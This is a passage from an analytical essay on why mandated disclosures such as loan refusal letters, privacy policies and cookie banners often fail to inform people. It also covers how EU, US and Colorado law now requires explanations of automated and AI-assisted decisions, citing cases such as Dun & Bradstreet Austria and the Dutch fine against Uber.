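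National banks have a different supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title is the US government's current term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, it sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

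Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add less than it seems to because refused applicants can already get reasons by asking, but it would presumably end refusal letters that give no reasons. Independent audits would address the weakness that examiners found at the auto lenders if the auditors tested how lenders select reasons as well as whom the models reject.

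From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The woman could then see whether the bank had counted her rent, but an applicant to a lender that uses a thousand variables would have to search a much longer document.

### Whether applicants use the notices

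The CFPB described the notices as an educational tool, so the natural measure of success is how many refused applicants later correct an error or qualify for credit. The January 2025 findings cover how lenders chose their reasons, but not what applicants did with them. Lenders already hold some of the relevant records. A lender that sends letters without reasons could count how many people write back to ask for them, and any lender could check how many people who disputed a stated reason later got a loan.

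Complaints give outsiders a rougher view, since some people describe in their own words what a lender told them and what happened when they objected. But Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing those accounts.

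## Privacy notices and cookie banners

A loan applicant may receive only a handful of adverse action notices in her life, each about a decision that already matters to her. She sees privacy notices every day, often from companies she has barely heard of, about uses of her data that she may never be aware of. If she applies for the loan online, she will probably agree to the privacy policies of the bank, the comparison site and the search engine that led her there.

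### The notice-and-consent model

Under the notice-and-consent model, a company tells people what it does with their data, and each person agrees or goes elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, preferred this approach to new legislation in the late 1990s. McDonald and Cranor explain the economic case for it in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. Shoppers can't see how a website treats their data, but a published policy should let them compare sites before they commit, as a nutrition label does for food. Sites should then compete on privacy.

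The FTC measured progress by surveying hundreds of commercial websites, and each year more of them had a privacy policy. But no general rule governed a policy's length, readability or content. The FTC could act against a company that broke its published promises, which gave companies a reason to promise little.

Any single policy is easy to defend. Ten minutes of reading is not much to ask of someone who is about to hand over her bank details. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor worked out what it would take to read the policy of every site an American visited, once a year:

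1,462 sites × 2,514 words ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 244 hours.

Reading the privacy policies would take 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. This estimate uses the median word count of policies from 75 popular sites and a reading speed typical of someone with a high school education. Other reasonable inputs gave totals between 181 and 304 hours a year. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, judging by how long volunteers needed to find a company's street address near the end of a policy.

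The number of sites is the weakest input, because nobody had measured it over a whole year. The number of different sites people visited from home in a month was about 74% of four times the weekly number, since they returned to some of them. McDonald and Cranor estimated the yearly number by applying a similar reduction to twelve times the monthly number. People have more chances to revisit sites over a year than over a month, so this estimate is probably too high. But half as many sites would still mean 20 minutes of reading a day. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, said in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) that even she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

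### Longer policies

The average privacy policy quadrupled in length between 2000 and 2021, according to *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022), which collected more than 50,000 policy texts from 1996 to 2021. By 2021, the policies in that collection were about as hard to read as articles in the Harvard Law Review. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) gives a smaller increase in length, from a median of 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. Its collection includes more of the less popular sites, which tend to have shorter policies.

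Wagner asked whether new privacy laws had changed what companies did with data or had merely produced box-ticking. Policies grew markedly longer after both the GDPR and California's privacy act took effect, and they described increasingly invasive practices. Wagner concluded that the laws had not substantially improved privacy. Some of the extra length can be necessary, though, because a company that must describe more rights needs more words. A longer policy can therefore be more useful to a regulator even if fewer customers finish it.

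Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, studied the documents of 11 LLM providers and found their policies about 53.6% longer than those for traditional software. The policies were vague and required college-level reading. Some of the detail was in separate documents, such as Anthropic's 24 help articles on privacy. Tao and colleagues also cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used to train models.

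### Agreeing to give up a child

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested how closely people read what they agree to. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network whose terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Sovern quotes the clause on a consumer law blog; it bound childless users until 2050.

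In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study of students signing up for a fictitious social network, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that needed about half an hour. No one could skip the terms of service, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The study reports that 98% missed the clauses about giving up a first-born child and about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Only 2% noticed these clauses but 7% declined the terms, so most of those who declined must have had some other reason.

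*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, of whom 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that asked for a kidney or another "redundant organ". These participants had little at stake, as they thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterwards. But real customers seem no more careful. An earlier study that the paper cites tracked over 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

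People describe their own behavior quite differently. In a survey the pair also cite, 65% of respondents over 50 said they read privacy policies. Such self-reports are poor evidence of whether a disclosure works, as were those of the patients who felt well informed by consent forms they had not understood.

### How banners steer the choice

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognise them later. European law requires consent for most cookies, so sites ask for it in a banner. Most people could read a banner in a few seconds, but its design can determine whether they consent.

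*SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, reports that removing the refusal button from a cookie banner's first screen has the largest effect on consent, raising it by 20 to 30 percentage points. The extra visitors who agree have learnt nothing new about the site, so their consent mostly reflects the button's placement.

Researchers isolate such effects by changing one feature of a banner and keeping the rest constant. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), for example, the same people saw banners with and without a "reject all" button, and the researchers recorded whether they accepted, refused or submitted their own settings. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) found that highlighting "accept" or ticking boxes in advance also substantially raised acceptance. Yet about as many people refused when refusing took five or six extra clicks as when they had a simple yes-or-no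 choice. Some visitors are evidently willing to make the effort to refuse, and hiding the option may affect their choices more than making it tedious.

Changing the wording usually has less effect. *SoK* reports that many variations in button labels had no significant effect, although in *(Un)informed Consent* more people refused when the banner used the word "cookies".

Many experiments use invented banners, which limits what they can show about real ones. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) built eight mock news sites to test combinations of design nudges, including a blue "agree" button. Real sites use many colours and layouts that such a test leaves out. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) instead measures how strongly each button stands out on real websites' banners.

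*Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites in which 86% of those whose cookie banners offered a "reject" option used visual cues to nudge users towards accepting. Many site owners buy their banners from specialist suppliers, and *SoK* reports that 38% of these suppliers supported no design without nudges. An owner who wanted a neutral banner might therefore have to change supplier.

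Even refusing cookies may have little to do with privacy. In field data from *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), desktop users refused everything more often when the banner popped up in a corner than when it ran along the bottom of the page, probably because the pop-up annoyed them and they closed it with the "X". On phones, where both kinds of banner cover much of the screen, there was no significant difference.

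### Checking that a refusal works

An auditor can check whether a site honours refusals by opening it in a clean browser, clicking "reject", and recording which cookies still arrive. Screenshots of the banner are not enough, because a site that ignores refusals can display the same banner as one that honours them.

Auditors can use software to refuse cookies automatically. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) describes a tool called BannerClick, which looks for words such as "reject" and searches the settings if it finds none. In a test on 524 websites, it refused successfully on 377, and another 81 offered no way to refuse. The test measured whether refusal can be automated on a large scale, but not how many sites then complied. *SoK* reports that telling sites about unlawful banners did not consistently improve the banners, so finding violations doesn't guarantee a remedy.

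### Short labels and who checks them

A short standard format should help if the trouble with privacy notices is their length and design. Wagner cites research in which readers understood a privacy policy significantly better when it was presented as a table. Websites did not adopt the format, and ordinary prose was still the norm in 2021.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), an earlier scheme launched in 2001, tried to spare users from reading privacy policies. A website described its practices in a standard code, and software compared them with the user's stated preferences. No law required P3P, and few sites used it. Many of the coded policies contained errors, which site owners seldom corrected. P3P also could not verify that the code matched the written policy, or that either matched what the site did.

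Privacy seals had a similar weakness, even though an outside body awarded them. McDonald and Cranor cite a study finding that companies with a seal from TRUSTe, one of the main providers, typically had less protective policies than companies without one. TRUSTe required only basic standards, so a visitor who took the seal as a sign of better privacy would often have been wrong.

Apple and Google have since added short privacy labels to their app stores, which list the kinds of data an app collects in a common format and make apps easier to compare. But developers fill in the labels themselves and are responsible for their accuracy. Research on apps' full privacy policies gives some idea of the risk that labels are wrong. One study that Wagner cites found that 40% of mobile apps behaved inconsistently with their policies, and another found misleading statements in 14% of policies.

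Neither study tested the labels, so these percentages do not measure how often labels are wrong. A developer who misdescribes an app in a long policy can also misdescribe it in a short label, and readers may find the error more convincing there because the label is clearly laid out. App stores are well placed to catch such errors because they have a copy of every app and can run it and record what data it sends.

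### Cookie reform in the European Union

European cookie rules come from the ePrivacy Directive, which each member state puts into national law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It included Article 88b, which would have required websites to obey a privacy setting in the visitor's browser. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council deleted Article 88b.

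| | Law in force | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the cookie rule | ePrivacy Directive | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive |
| Websites must obey a browser signal | No | Yes, with an exemption for media | No |
| Explicit rule on one-click refusal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | None specified | 6 months | 4 months |

The Council would also let sites count their own visitors without consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the figures must be anonymous and aggregated, and the site may not share the data or combine it with data from elsewhere. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which announces this position, is on a web page that first shows visitors a banner asking them to accept cookies for anonymous, aggregated statistics. The proposed rule would probably make such a banner unnecessary.

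One-click refusal addresses the design choice with the largest measured effect, provided the button is on the first screen. It would not by itself stop a site from making the "accept" button brighter. The four-month wait would also do little to reduce the number of banners. Someone who regularly visits 100 sites and refuses on all of them could still face about 300 banners a year, whereas one browser setting could have handled most of them.

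Lobbyists fought hard over that setting. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) calls Article 88b the only proposal in the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies. Google wanted it removed, arguing that the signal relied on a "proven-failed architecture" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). P3P did fail, but websites could ignore it, whereas most would have had to obey the new signal.

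Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model* reports that publishers had a different objection. They feared that central settings would give browser makers control and strengthen companies that already act as gatekeepers. The worry is reasonable because Google makes a leading browser and earns much of its money from advertising, but it is hard to reconcile with Google's own opposition to the signal. Rijo's (2026) *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* reports that a coalition wants the signal back, in a form that lets users decide separately for each company and each purpose.

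None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to adopt a position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027, and then negotiate a final text with the Council. The Council's version would give member states 24 months after that to change their national laws, so no member state would have to apply the new cookie rules before 2029.

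## Why organisations write explanations that say little

Consent forms, refusal letters and privacy notices come from different laws, but they lost their usefulness in much the same way. Lawmakers begin with a real problem, such as borrowers who cannot tell what a loan will cost, and require the better-informed party to explain. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that this remedy is appealing because it costs the government almost nothing, leaves prices and products alone, and attracts few opponents. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state interest rates and fees, by 92 votes to none. An official can also enforce such a duty simply by asking to see the document.

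The organisation's lawyers decide what the explanation should contain, and their job is to keep the organisation out of court. When the duty to explain is vague, they include everything. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than 20 side effects of aspirin and ask which of them a doctor must mention. A lawyer's safest answer is all of them, because a patient is far more likely to sue over a missing risk than over an unnecessary one. This caution produces 20-page consent forms. When a regulator supplies the wording, as the CFPB does for refusal letters, the safest course is to copy it, which produces one-line refusals.

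Vendors make it easy for organisations to give cautious explanations that say little. A vendor that sells one template to hundreds of customers has to leave out whatever is particular to each case, which is usually what the reader needs. The Clery Act requires American colleges to publish crime statistics for students and staff, and companies sell software to do this. Experts whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite suspect that many colleges simply send off the numbers the software gives them.

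Readers find that these documents seldom help, so they stop opening them. One observer visited dormitories on the day the crime reports arrived and found bins full of them.

Regulators hear little of this. People who haven't read a notice don't complain about it, and people who receive a false reason usually can't tell. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, adds that regulators generally don't test disclosures in the field or revise them later. When the US Environmental Protection Agency redesigned the fuel-economy labels on cars, it did no field testing and admitted that it might not learn how the new labels affected buyers until they were in use. Lawmakers do hear about new scandals, and they often respond by requiring another item in the disclosure.

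This account is a reconstruction from three histories, and the order of events varies between them. Judges created informed consent, for example, while in US credit the regulator supplied the template. But in all three fields, an organisation could usually satisfy whoever checked its documents without showing that readers had learnt anything.

### When an informative reason pays

A bank can end up sending empty letters without wanting to mislead anyone, simply because they cost less. If it considers only costs and penalties, it gains from giving an informative reason only if

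q × F > c + d,

where q is the chance that an inspector detects an empty reason, F is the penalty, c is the extra cost of writing an informative reason, and d is the cost of the disputes that a candid reason invites. For the woman who asked for $20,000, c would pay for someone to look up the income figure the bank used. The cost of dealing with her complaint, once she saw that the figure left out her rent, would be part of d.

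Suppose, for illustration, that F is $20,000 and c + d is $30. Then q must exceed 30 ÷ 20,000, or 0.15%, which is about one empty letter in 667.

| What inspectors do | q | Expected penalty per empty letter | Cheaper for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only that a notice exists | 0 | $0 | Empty reason |
| Compare 1 letter in 1,000 with the decision record | 0.1% | $20 | Empty reason |
| Compare 2 letters in 1,000, and recognise every empty reason | 0.2% | $40 | Informative reason |
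| Compare 20 letters in 1,000, but recognise only one empty reason in ten | 0.2% | $40 | Informative reason |

On these figures, inspectors do not need to examine many letters. A larger fine can make up for a small q. If q is 0.01%, for instance, the fine would have to exceed $300,000 per letter. If inspectors check only that a notice exists, q is zero and no fine is large enough. In medicine, both q and F seem to be low. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that patients apparently bring few informed-consent suits except alongside malpractice claims, that they win few, and that damages are modest.

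The crime reports show how large d can be. A college that encourages students to report crimes will have more crimes to publish, so it looks more dangerous than one that discourages it.

The inequality leaves out what the bank might gain from informative letters. If one refused applicant in 40 came back for a smaller loan and the bank earned $1,500 on each loan, the letters would bring in an average of $37.50 each, enough to cover their cost even without an inspector. The inequality also leaves out conscience, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that many organisations dutifully obey disclosure rules.

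Inspectors can also make mistakes. If r is the chance that an inspector wrongly penalises a candid reason, and b is the bank's benefit from candour, the condition becomes

(q − r) × F + b > c + d.

If a bank thinks it is more likely to be fined for writing its own explanation than for copying the regulator's sample wording, raising the fine would give it a stronger reason to copy.

It also matters whether a regulator fines a bank for each letter or for the whole batch, because a bank usually chooses the wording for all its letters at once. Giving better reasons to 1,000 refused applicants would cost $30,000, so a single fine of $20,000 would not be enough to deter vague letters, even if the bank were certain to be caught.

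### The argument that mandated disclosure must fail

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers, organisations and readers all complete a long series of difficult tasks, and that this rarely happens. They do not think better enforcement would solve the problem.

Lawmakers must choose a problem that information can solve and then decide how much information people need. Asking people how much they want is little help. In one large study, 83% of patients wanted to hear about any serious side effect, however rare, although people typically use only a fraction of documents much shorter than such a list would be. Lawmakers must also word the duty, which they can do precisely if the facts are already well known, as with cigarette warnings. Otherwise they tend to leave organisations unsure what to disclose.

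Even willing organisations find it hard to work out what the duty requires, gather the facts and present them clearly. Under the Clery Act, colleges count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so a robber who holds up five people together adds one crime to the total. An expert who audited colleges said she had never found one that complied completely. Unwilling organisations can follow the letter of the rule while explaining little. One hospital unit gave patients the same consent statement for every procedure, just before the procedure began.

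Readers must find the information, understand it and apply it to their decision. In one study of women with above-average literacy, 30% answered none of three simple questions about chance and percentages correctly. Many people also do not want to make the decision. Bubb describes a study, cited in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, in which half of patients preferred to leave the choice of treatment to their doctor.

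The most important premise in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) is that even a good disclosure competes with all the others for the reader's time, which the book calls the accumulation problem. In one example, the CFPB redesigned a mortgage form and tested it carefully. The form did well in the laboratory, but a borrower signing for a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, and no single agency has the power to reduce that number. The book compares attention to a common pasture where each lawmaker grazes animals without counting those already there.

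Finally, they argue that attempts to fix mandated disclosure do not last. Decades of simplification have achieved little, in their view, and lawmakers keep adding new items to disclose. Disclosure can also do harm. It helps educated people most, and a formally correct notice can defeat a customer's claim that a company hid an oppressive contract term. They conclude that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure, or at least presume against it.

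Each of these obstacles is real, but a disclosure can do some good without overcoming all of them. Even if most applicants ignored their refusal letters, a legal aid office that read a few hundred of them might notice a pattern. The argument depends on every step being necessary. If success took eight steps and each went well four times in five, all eight would go well only about one time in six.

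### What the critics accept and reject

In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say but points out that they never define success, and any disclosure fails if the standard is high enough. Craswell also distinguishes between helping people choose among the products already on sale and pushing sellers to improve those products, two aims that Ben-Shahar and Schneider tend to treat as one. Poor comprehension scores are strong evidence against a disclosure meant to help people choose, but they do not show whether sellers have improved their products.

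Bubb accepts much of the critique and expects that careful cost-benefit analysis would lead to the repeal of many disclosure rules. But Bubb argues that a general presumption against disclosure would cut short the effort to find out which rules work. The best evidence against abandoning disclosure rules comes from nutrition labels on salad dressing. Before a 1990 US law required these labels, producers typically labelled low-fat dressings but not high-fat ones. Shoppers could have inferred that an unlabelled dressing was high in fat, but many evidently did not, because sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once every bottle had a label.

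Disclosure can also change behaviour without making people better informed. Bubb describes a study in which calorie labels at Starbucks cut the average calories per purchase by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories. The labels may have worked by drawing attention to calories. A health department might be satisfied with that result, but a lender that only made applicants think harder about debt would not have explained its decision.

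Other critics reply that firms exploit inattentive readers whether or not the law requires disclosure. Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, asks whether people who receive unfair fine print should just be on their own once disclosure mandates are gone. Willis (2015), in the Regulatory Review essay *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, argues that the underlying problem is weak regulation. The essay discusses sales in which a dealer hands over a car before the financing is final. The buyer gives up her old car and stops looking for a loan, so the dealer can later press her to accept a more expensive one. A clearer form would not prevent this, and dealers could do it even if no disclosure were required.

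Ben-Shahar and Schneider answered their critics in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites* (2015). They said they opposed rules requiring one party to a transaction to give the other information, and had never opposed reporting to regulators, such as tax returns or emissions figures. They also conceded a few modest successes, though they thought the failures far outweighed them. The concession makes their position more defensible but weakens the claim that failure is inherent in the method. They still don't answer Willis's point, since they offer no general replacement for the rules they would repeal.

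### Effects on the organisation that discloses

A disclosure that almost nobody reads can still change the organisation that writes it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this the telltale heart effect, after an Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. One study they review compared five fast-food chains that had outlets in areas requiring calorie labels with four chains in areas that did not require them. The chains subject to the rule added more healthy main dishes, even though most studies had found that labels had little or no effect on customers. But average calories per main dish changed no differently in the two groups, so the menus may have looked healthier without becoming lower in calories overall.

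The evidence on household appliances is stronger. After the European Union required energy labels, so many products reached the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++. Yet researchers found only weak evidence that buyers responded to energy labels. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that sellers overestimate how closely customers look, and doubt that the effect will last once sellers realise this. Disclosure may have a more durable effect through a different mechanism. An essay by another critic in The Regulatory Review suggests that producing information for disclosure can prompt a firm to review its own conduct.

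If lending works in a similar way, a bank that must give "age of automobile" as a reason for refusing a loan might drop the variable rather than defend it. Applicants would then benefit even if none of them read the refusal letter. But the bank would first have to know which variables led to its refusals, and the auto lenders that the CFPB examined had not validated their methods for identifying those variables.

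Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers earned more if the people they advised made a wrong estimate. When the experimenters revealed this conflict of interest, the advisers did better and the people they advised did worse than when it stayed hidden. A related survey suggests that disclosure makes exaggeration seem more acceptable. People asked to imagine earning $50 if someone overestimated the number of jelly beans in a jar judged it less unethical to exaggerate the number if the other person knew about the bonus. The researchers call this moral licensing. It is uncertain whether giving reasons has the same effect, because refusal letters do not usually disclose a conflict of interest. But a lender could easily come to feel that sending the letter had fulfilled its duty to be fair.

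### Which failures better design could prevent

The accumulation of notices is a problem with disclosure itself. A regulator can improve its own notice but cannot give people more time to read, so privacy notices would remain largely unread even if every company wrote a good one. A notice also cannot give readers rights they do not have. If a bank may lawfully ignore an applicant's rent, she can learn from a perfect explanation only that the bank ignored it.

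The accumulation of disclosures matters much less for refusal letters, because applicants receive so few of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider aimed their argument at standard, pre-packaged information that lawmakers think people need. A reason drawn from one applicant's case is a different kind of disclosure, though it may not be if the lender picks the reason from a printed list.

Some evidence suggests that relevant letters work. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which some older Americans received a letter comparing what different Medicare drug plans would cost them personally. 28% of recipients changed plan, compared with 17% of the others, and recipients' predicted costs fell by about $100 a year on average. In another experiment, a simpler letter raised the share of people claiming a tax credit by 6 percentage points, from a base of 14%. These results count against the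 claim that simplification never achieves much, but both letters offered readers a financial benefit, which many refusal letters cannot do.

Most of the problems with refusal letters therefore seem to come from design: sample phrases that protect the lender, no testing on readers, and inspections that may check only that a letter exists. Changing the sample phrases alone might not help for long. Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension* describes Willis's warning that firms will "run circles around" disclosures that did well in a laboratory. Willis would instead make firms show that their customers understand what they buy. A similar rule would give lenders an incentive to write clearly, but applicants can understand a reason that is false, so inspectors would still have to compare the letters with the decision records.

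## What the law now requires of automated decisions, and what organisations have delivered

When an AI system helps to refuse someone a loan, a job or a flat, the law may require the deployer to give her up to three things: a notice that it uses AI, a description of the AI's role (for instance, that a model scored her application and a loan officer looked at the score), and a reason why the result went against her. A bank could send every refused applicant the same truthful notice and the same accurate role description. By the measure applied earlier to a thousand refusals, the two together would remove 0 bits of uncertainty about the cause. Several of the new laws nevertheless require nothing beyond the notice and the role description.

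### A mobile phone contract in Vienna

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, in a dispute over €10 a month. The facts of the case show how little an organisation may offer as an explanation, and how readily an official may accept it.

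A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had explained too little. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had met its duty, although the agency had told her nothing more since the judgment.

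CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she would need. The expert said she needed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

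The CJEU instead held that neither sending someone a formula nor describing every step complies, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. Because the explanation must cover what was actually applied, the agency has to explain any difference between the real assessment and the score she received.

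The court also suggested that a national judge could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have altered the result. A bank might tell the woman with the lodger, "with $400 more a month we would have lent you $20,000", which she could act on. A bank that wanted to say little could write "with twice your income" instead. That might also be true, but only someone able to rerun the model would know that a much smaller rise was enough.

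A company that claims information is a trade secret must now give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

CK's case came to light by luck, because she had received both a good score and a refusal. If the agency had sent her a bad score with the same sentence about equal weighting, she would have had no evidence that anything was wrong. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one, after which the case had to return to Vienna.

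This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that under a 2023 ruling a credit score itself counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right therefore applies to the credit agency even when the other company sends the refusal. It probably doesn't cover a lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence.

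### Uber's driver accounts

The GDPR also forbids most decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this rule. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with no human involved. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority also found Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. In the regulator's view, a message saying that an account is inactive does not explain the decision.

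Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The fine is poor evidence of what a bad explanation costs, because the authority did not divide it between breaching the ban on automated decisions and failing to inform. An earlier fine arising from the same complaint gives a better idea. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, lists a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, about 1% of the later sum.

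Uber's drivers noticed the decisions because their income stopped. They needed a human rights organisation to file one complaint for more than 170 of them before a regulator would act, and a Swiss digital rights group helped them seek their data. The complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, six years before the large fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that companies had overturned or were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. In the bank's calculation, F can be very large while q stays small and the payment is far off.

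Many people may not know enough to complain. PPC Land describes a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. The rule may also loosen, because the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed letting companies rely on automated decisions alone even where a human could have decided.

### Newer European rights

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, suits the refused borrower better than the GDPR does. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. If the borrower asks, the lender must give her a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, let her give her own view, and review the decision. If she doesn't ask, the lender need only tell her, when it refuses her, that it used automated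 processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers areas beyond credit, such as hiring, education and public benefits. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain what role the system played in reaching it and what its main elements were. Describing the system's role doesn't explain why the decision was made. Explaining the main elements seems to require reasons, but a deployer could try to comply by naming the system's score as the main element.

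The act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. Article 86 covers only systems the act classes as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules for such systems in these areas to December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

### Colorado's statute and its draft rules

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its duties took effect. The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits.

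A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered system, and a prominent link near the point where people apply is enough. Most hospitals and other health organisations are exempt from the main duties. They owe patients only a "general notice of use of advanced technologies", from which a patient would learn very little, and they may include it in their other notices about patient rights.

After a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The statute does not require the deployer to give a reason. The applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of data it used. If she asks, the deployer must also tell her how to request her data and correct mistakes in it, but she has no right to correct predictions or scores. Crosman says a bank must show a refused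 customer all the data its AI used, which is more than the statute requires. The applicant can also have a person reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado attorney general's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) would add the missing reason. Letters would have to give the principal reasons "with specificity" and could not cite only internal standards or policies. The draft's examples of acceptable reasons include "credit score and length of employment" and "health condition information", which are about as specific as "age of automobile". An applicant could not tell from the second example which condition counted against her, or whether the deployer had recorded it correctly.

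Other parts of the draft are much more demanding. A deployer that relied on an inference about someone must state the inference and the data behind it, and one that relied on a score must disclose the score. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because a model put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. She would learn all of that from the letter, but not which entry in her rental history raised her risk score or what score would have qualified her for the normal deposit. She would at least know which records to check.

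The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) schedules a hearing for 26 October, and the statute gives the attorney general until 1 January to adopt final rules. Companies may argue that a duty to give reasons goes beyond the statute, which mentions only the system's role. The attorney general could point out that legislators wanted the rules to ensure "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions".

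The law covers only systems whose outputs "materially influence" a decision, and Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, notes that the attorney general has asked for comments on how to define this. The statute exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. A bank that has a language model summarise each application for a loan officer might therefore owe the applicant nothing under the statute, although an unflattering summary can easily sway the officer.

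Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can act on a bad disclosure, and applicants cannot sue under the act. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can bring a case, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly, so a first offence may well carry no penalty. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on changes made to reduce risk, which would not show what information the system had about a particular applicant. Legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

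### California, Australia and the least a lender could send

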